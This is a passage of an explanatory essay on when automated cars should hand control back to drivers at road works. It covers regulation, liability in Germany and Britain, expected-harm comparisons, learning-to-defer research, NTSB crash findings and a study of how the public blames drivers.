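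It may also be hard to learn how often driverless vehicles stop in unsafe places. The draft would require makers to report when a vehicle fails to reach a mitigated risk condition. But in a second comment, *ADS* (2026), SAE interprets the draft as not requiring a report when a vehicle reaches that condition but stops somewhere unsafe. If SAE is right, a robotaxi that stopped in a live lane beside a row of cones would not appear in the figures.

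Germany added rules for driverless vehicles to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The vehicle must be able to stop by itself in the safest place it can reach and switch on its hazard lights. A human "technical supervisor" must be available remotely, though not to steer. If the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to get round a closure, it must stop, propose a manoeuvre and wait for the supervisor to approve it. Like other remote assistance, this works only if the vehicle detects the problem.

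### Who decides how much uncertainty is too much?

The UN's requirements for Level 3 takeover requests do not set a confidence threshold. A manufacturer could apply for approval of a system that issues a request when confidence in its lane detection falls below 90%, one that waits until 60%, or one that does not use confidence scores.

The maker's choice still has to satisfy the approval authority. The maker must declare which situations trigger a request for the driver to take over, and show that drivers get enough time to do so safely. Where the regulation sets no specific test, the system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver. An authority could reject a 60% threshold if it led to collisions that such a driver would avoid, but it would need evidence from road works to know whether it did.

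At Level 2, the maker decides which conditions are system boundaries and what lead time is "appropriate". The draft rules for driverless vehicles also let the maker set the threshold in its safety case, subject to review. This flexibility is reasonable, because a score of 90% can mean different things in two systems. However, drivers and road agencies cannot tell from an approval how uncertain a system must be before it requests help.

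### Who answers for a crash in Germany?

The UN regulations govern the vehicle and leave drivers' duties and liability to national law. Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, a person who switches on a Level 3 system is still legally the driver, but may look away while using it as intended. The driver must stay alert enough to take back control without undue delay when the system issues a takeover request or when "obvious circumstances" show that it can no longer be used as intended.

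If a Level 3 car follows an old lane marking into road works and injures a worker before issuing any takeover request, the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is liable even without being at fault, and the compulsory insurance pays. The law also presumes that the driver was at fault, but the driver can rebut this by showing that looking away was permitted. This would be harder if flashing lights and a queue of braking cars had made the road works obvious. If a defect in the system caused the crash, the maker may also be liable, and the insurer can try to recover its money from the maker.

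Suppose the car issues a takeover request 2.5 seconds before reaching the cones and hits the worker **during the takeover**. The keeper's liability is the same. The driver's fault depends on whether the driver responded without undue delay, which the Act does not define in seconds. A driver who looked up at once but had no time to steer has a good defence. That defence is not open to someone who had nine seconds and finished a game before responding. The system must keep driving safely until the driver takes over, so a late request also strengthens the case against the maker.

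After the takeover, the person at the wheel has the ordinary duties of a driver. But if a crash happens one second later, a court may still have to consider whether the car handed over control too late for anyone to avoid it.

Regulation No. 157 requires cars to store data on the interactions between system and driver, so investigators of such a dispute can establish when the car asked the driver to take over and when the driver did. They may also need camera images and the maker's own records to determine whether the car should have detected the road works sooner.

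In Britain, by contrast, a joint report by the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales concluded that a person in a self-driving car should not need to monitor the road, but has to be receptive to a request to take over. The request should be a clear signal to more than one sense and leave enough time to understand the situation. Under that approach, a driver who missed obvious cones while the car was driving itself would have a stronger defence than in Germany, and more would depend on whether the car should have issued a request.

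## When does uncertainty justify handing control back?

Makers of Level 3 systems largely decide for themselves how uncertain a system must be before it asks the driver to take over. A handover is justified only if it leads to less expected harm than the car's other options, such as slowing down or stopping. The system's failure to work out which line to follow isn't enough reason by itself, because a driver who has been watching a film may be even less able to find the open lane.

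### Comparing the driver with the system

Each option has an expected harm:

expected harm = chance of failure × harm if it fails + cost of the option itself

For a handover, the last term is the risk from the transfer itself. Even a driver who picks the right lane may brake too hard or steer unsteadily, and the cars behind have to react. In *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), an expert says that risk is higher during handovers.

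That risk is hard to quantify. Xu and colleagues cite research that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. But they also report that California's test programme recorded over 160,000 disengagements and over 100 accident reports, which could mean a rate nearer one in 1,600. Neither figure shows how many of the accidents were caused by transferring control to the driver.

Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar choice, in which a program can either answer or pass the case on. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces this work to a 1970 paper by Chow. In rejection learning, the program receives a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, so it does this whenever its own expected error is higher than that penalty. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) describes an alternative, learning to defer, which replaces the fixed penalty with the expected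 error of the person who would decide instead. The two methods are equivalent if that person is equally reliable in every case.

FHWA notes that older drivers, drowsy drivers and those who have had the automation on for longer tend to respond more slowly. A takeover rule that considers only lane confidence ignores these differences, as rejection learning does. The comparison with driving is limited, though, because a program that hands a case to a person can usually wait for the answer, while a car at 65 mph gets 29 m closer to the cones every second.

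### What else the car can do

Slowing down early gives everyone more time. At 65 mph, a car with ten seconds' notice is 291 m from the cones. If it brakes at 3 m/s² to 40 mph, it reaches them in 15 seconds instead of ten. With three seconds' notice, the same braking gains only 0.7 seconds, but the car still reaches the cones at 40 mph, with 38% of its original kinetic energy.

The car can also **follow the vehicle ahead**, but that vehicle may hide an obstacle until the last moment. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles while using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. Moments before each crash, the car ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicles.

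One of the crashes also shows why stopping in a live lane is dangerous. On a night in March 2024, two cars were standing in the left lane in road works on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia when the Ford hit the rear one at 72 mph and pushed it into the other, killing both of their drivers. Neither the Ford's driver nor its systems had braked or steered. The stationary cars were a 2012 Hyundai and a 2006 Toyota, but an automated car that stopped in the same lane because it could not continue would have been just as exposed.

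**Rerouting** avoids the problem altogether, provided the car learns of the works before the last exit.

**Remote help** depends on how quickly someone answers. During a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo's cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day but had sometimes asked for confirmation first, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Bryant Walker Smith, a specialist in the law of automated driving, quotes this explanation in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* and also points out that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. A large road closure could cause a similar backlog if it confused many cars at once.

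### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, except for the speeds and distances. A car travelling at 65 mph reaches a point where the painted lines and the cones mark different paths, and there is a 20% chance that its planned path is wrong. A crash at full speed counts as 100 points of harm. If harm is proportional to the square of speed, the same crash at 40 mph counts as 38. Slowing down also halves the chance of a wrong path, because the car can collect more images before it has to choose one. A car that stops in a live lane has a 1% chance per minute of being hit at full speed.

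| Option | Chance of failure | Harm if it fails | Added cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue at 65 mph | 20% | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Slow to 40 mph | 10% | 38 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Follow the vehicle ahead at 65 mph | 8% | 100 | 0 | 8 |
| Stop in the lane for five minutes | 5% | 100 | 1 | 6 |
| Stop and get remote help within two minutes | 2% | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Leave at an earlier exit | 0.5% | 100 | 0.5 | 1 |

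The added cost comes from braking in traffic or, for the earlier exit, from the longer drive. In the remote help row, we assume that the advice is right and that the car then creeps through safely.

If the driver doesn't respond in time to a request to take over, the car stays on the system's path, which has a chance *m* of being wrong (20% here). If the driver does take over in time, which has a chance *t*, there is a chance *d* that the driver chooses the wrong path. The total chance of failure is therefore (1 − *t*)*m* + *td*.

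| Driver | Takes over in time (*t*) | Then goes wrong (*d*) | Chance of failure | Cost of transfer | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, attentive | 99% | 1% | 1.2% | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Level 3, looking away, ten seconds' notice | 95% | 2% | 2.9% | 1 | 3.9 |
| Level 3, looking away, three seconds' notice | 50% | 40% | 30% | 3 | 33 |

If the car has no earlier exit or remote help available, handing control to an attentive driver is clearly the best choice. Handing control to a Level 3 driver with ten seconds' notice is slightly better than slowing down. With only three seconds' notice, handing over to that driver is worse than doing nothing, even though the system is just as uncertain, so the car should slow down instead.

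The best choice also depends on how uncertain the system is. This table gives the range of *m* for which each option has the lowest expected harm, if everything else stays the same:

| Driver | Continue | Slow down | Ask the driver | Stop in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, attentive | Below 1.2% | 1.2% to 1.6% | Above 1.6% | Never |
| Level 3, ten seconds | Below 1.2% | 1.2% to 14% | 14% to 62% | Above 62% |
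| Level 3, three seconds | Below 1.2% | 1.2% to 26% | Never | Above 26% |

The result for ten seconds is sensitive to the failure rate. If drivers who took over failed 4% of the time instead of 2%, the handover would carry a penalty of 5.8 points and slowing down would be better. The result for three seconds is much less sensitive, because the failure rate would have to fall from 30% to below 2% before a late handover was better than slowing down.

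A car can also combine options by slowing down while it waits for the driver to take over. With ten seconds' notice, slowing to 40 mph reduces the expected harm from 3.9 to about 3.1 points, even without counting the five extra seconds. With three seconds' notice, the combination's expected harm is 15.4 points, far more than that of slowing down alone, because a startled driver may still steer the wrong way. The car can still sound a warning, but it should keep steering and braking until the driver is ready.

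Stopping is a much better option if the car can get out of traffic. If a refuge beside the road cut the risk of being hit by 90%, the penalty for a five-minute stop there would be 1.5 points, lower than for the handover with ten seconds' notice. Remote help becomes a worse option as the wait gets longer, and after 3.8 minutes it is no better than slowing down. A driverless car has to choose among these options because it has nobody to hand over to.

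### Always hand back before road works

One policy avoids the calculation by returning control before all road works. *Automated Vehicle System And Method For Changing From Automated-mode To Manual-mode* (Agarwal, Hilnbrand and Laur, 2019), a patent application from the car-parts supplier Delphi, describes such a system. It detects road works from signs, cones, barricades, workers or machinery, or from a radio broadcast or digital map. When the car is less than 200 m away, the system switches from automated to manual mode but leaves automatic braking on.

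One argument for handing control back at road works is that the lane markings and landmarks the automation normally relies on may be missing or unreliable. FHWA goes further and places road works outside the operational design domain of many systems. Handing control back can also prevent some silent failures, as long as the car detects the works. Drivers can take over if the notice is early enough, as all 17 did on the Swedish test track that Pipkorn and colleagues used.

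The Delphi design gives much less notice than that. A car covers 200 m in 6.9 seconds at 65 mph and in 5.5 seconds at 130 km/h, while the Swedish drivers had 9 to 11 seconds at lower speeds. Agarwal and colleagues define the car as "proximate" to road works when it becomes "preferable" for the occupant to drive, but this assumes that handing over control is preferable without showing why. They acknowledge that the occupant may be unable to take control, but leave the alternatives to other patent documents.

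An earlier Delphi patent, *Automated vehicle control with time to take-over compensation* (Lambermont, Laur and colleagues, 2017), addresses part of this problem with a device that detects the operator's readiness when changing to manual control. Combining the two designs would be safer than using a fixed distance for every driver.

The patent office granted Aptiv the road works patent in May 2020, with narrower claims. *Automated vehicle system and method for changing from automated-mode to manual-mode* now requires a digital map that designates the works and a system that detects when a landmark on the map, such as a sign or lamp-post, is missing. This is useful because a missing landmark can reveal road works even where the old lane line still looks perfect. However, the patent doesn't show that the design works or that any car uses it.

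### Hand back only above a threshold

Handing over at every site also causes many unnecessary transfers. The alternative is to hand over only when measured uncertainty crosses a threshold. The case for this comes from research on rejection and deferral: a system that can detect when it is likely to fail can require the driver's attention only then.

In the earlier example, 15% of the alarms at the middle setting were true, just above the 14% at which a handover with ten seconds' notice becomes the best choice. At the most sensitive setting only 5% were true, so the car should respond to those alarms by slowing down. One system can therefore use a low threshold for slowing and a higher one for handing control back to the driver.

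The better policy depends on how often the car fails. Suppose an early handover at an average site adds 0.5 penalty points, so always handing over early adds 50 points across 100 sites. The threshold policy uses the middle alarm, which catches 90% of failures and goes off at 5% of the other sites. Each alarm leads to a handover that adds 3.9 points, and each missed failure adds 100.

If the car fails at 1% of sites, the threshold policy incurs a penalty of 33 points per 100 sites, which is less than always handing over. If it fails at 10%, the penalty rises to 153 points, mostly because of failures the alarm misses. The two policies break even at a failure rate of about 2.3%. A system that often fails at road works should therefore hand over every time, and relying on a threshold is justified only for a much better system. Nobody has published the failure rate needed to tell which kind of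 system a given car has.

The threshold for handing control back should also depend on how ready the driver is. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) reviews methods that estimate the uncertainty of both the program and the human expert and compare the two before deferring. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes deferring to one of several experts, with a penalty that depends on the expert and the case. In a car with remote support, the driver and the remote assistant could be two of these experts.

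But a driver's readiness is hard to measure. The Ford's driver-monitoring camera could not distinguish attention to the road from attention to an object in the driver's line of sight. The NTSB found that the Philadelphia driver could therefore have used her phone in a distracting way without triggering an alert. A takeover system relying on that camera could have given her the attentive driver's figure from the example, 1.5 points, when her true figure may have been closer to 33.

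### Never count on the driver

The NTSB's findings can also support the more radical position that a car should handle road works or stop safely without relying on anyone to take over. *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* (Funk, 2026) reports that the investigators consider hands-free systems convenient but no safer, because people rely on them too much and pay more attention to their phones and screens. If that is true of drivers who must watch the road, a manufacturer can hardly expect Level 3 drivers, who are allowed to look away, to do better.

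The NTSB doesn't draw this conclusion. It recommends better driver monitoring, stronger federal standards and changes to BlueCruise to reduce speeding, all of which keep the driver as supervisor. It also found that both crashes were probably beyond what Ford's collision avoidance systems could handle at the time. Removing the driver from the plan would not have improved those systems. However, the car in the road works was travelling at 72 mph where the limit was 45, and the investigators found that at 45 mph its systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the severity of the crash.

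In an essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2022), Smith proposes a minimum standard for how automated cars should stop when they cannot continue. He distinguishes the safest stop the automation can manage from the one it should manage, given the road and the rest of the vehicle. The car should stop outside the traffic lanes unless the road or a fault in the rest of the vehicle prevents it. Under this standard, the automation has failed if only its own limits prevent such a stop.

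At road works, this distinction would depend on whether the shoulder is open. If crews have closed it, stopping in the lane may be the best anyone could do. If it is open but the car can't interpret the cones well enough to reach it, Smith's standard would count stopping in the lane as a failure. Without such a standard, he argues, any system that always manages to stop somewhere could count as Level 4. He admits that it can be hard to separate the automation from the rest of the vehicle. A brake actuator, for example, could belong to either.

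Road agencies can make a safe stop easier. García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, most of them highway engineers in Valencia, argue that automated vehicles will inevitably have to stop at times, and discuss safe harbours and emergency refuge lanes where they could do so. In the worked example, a refuge cut the penalty for a five-minute stop from 6 points to 1.5. Road works often lack space for temporary refuges, so agencies may have to put them before the taper. The car would still need to detect the works in time to use them.

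The best outcome would be a system that can drive through road works itself, which is what PennDOT's tests aim for. Until makers can demonstrate one, "never count on the driver" means in practice that cars will slow down or stop at many road works, or avoid them. That is reasonable for a taxi company, which can choose its routes. Private owners may find it harder to accept a car that won't drive through road works when they could take the wheel themselves.

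### Share control gradually

The car can hand back control gradually, still helping with steering and speed while the driver recovers. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) models why this could help. Its simulated driver misjudges distances to surrounding vehicles by a random amount that depends on how far away they are, and acts only after a delay. If real drivers are like this just after a takeover, a sudden handover gives them full control when they are least able to use it. The size of these errors is an assumption in the model, though, so it can't show how much support drivers need.

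In the simplest form of gradual handover, the steering command is *a* × driver + (1 − *a*) × system, where *a* rises from 0 to 1 over several seconds. This works well if both are steering for the same lane and the driver is just unsteady. At road works, however, the driver may steer for the new lane and the system for the old one, 3.5 m away. When *a* is 0.5, the car then heads for the border between the two lanes, which is the same mistake as averaging two possible lanes.

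A safer design would let the driver choose the lane at once and share only the tasks on which the driver and the car don't conflict. The car could still brake for obstacles or leave more room ahead. The simulation software that Xu and colleagues used includes a mode that increases the gap to the vehicle in front during a handover. At 65 mph, increasing the gap from one second to two adds 29 m.

In the worked example, sharing control would mainly reduce the harm from the transfer itself. With ten seconds' notice, halving that harm would lower the total expected harm from 3.9 to 3.4 points. With three seconds' notice, eliminating it would still leave 30 points, because the driver would have had no time to find the right lane.

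### Is it fair to blame the driver?

A late handover can also shift blame to someone who could not have prevented the crash. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take this into account when assigning blame. In their study, 250 participants read about a partially automated car that suddenly told its driver to take over. The driver failed to respond and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been watching the road, using the car's screen or daydreaming.

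Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the situation and less able to avoid the crash, but they still blamed the driver most. In the researchers' model, responsibility ratings on a 100-point scale were about 65 points lower for the car and 56 points lower for the manufacturer than for the driver. Whether the driver had chosen to use the screen or had drifted into a daydream made no significant difference. These were online ratings of imaginary crashes, not court verdicts, but they suggest that manufacturers can expect the public to blame the driver even after a very late request to take over.

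Agreeing to supervise doesn't make a driver able to react in one second, and nobody can promise that their mind will never wander during an hour of uneventful driving. The usual argument for holding drivers responsible is that they accepted this duty, and it has some force at Level 2. Beckers and colleagues note that makers' terms of use require drivers to stay vigilant and ready to take over at any time. Someone who decides to read the news at 65 mph has made a later failure more likely, and could have prevented it by watching the road.

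The reply mostly fails at Level 3, where the driver agreed only to respond to requests to take over, and the maker told them they could look away from the road. If the request comes three seconds before the taper, the driver may have done everything they agreed to do.

Blame can also be shared. The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because she was distracted and impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis. It named her speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's inadequate integration of its speed management with BlueCruise, which allowed excessive speed in road works. This seems fair, because the driver made serious mistakes and Ford could have made them less deadly.

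How people assign blame can also affect how makers design handovers. Suppose a maker expects to be liable for all the harm its system causes while driving, but only a tenth of the harm after a handover. In the worked example, the maker would be liable for 4.8 points of harm if the car slowed down and only 3.3 if it handed over late, even though the late handover causes about seven times as much harm in total. Courts and regulators can remove this incentive to hand over late by holding the maker responsible for crashes that follow a request the driver had no time to act on.
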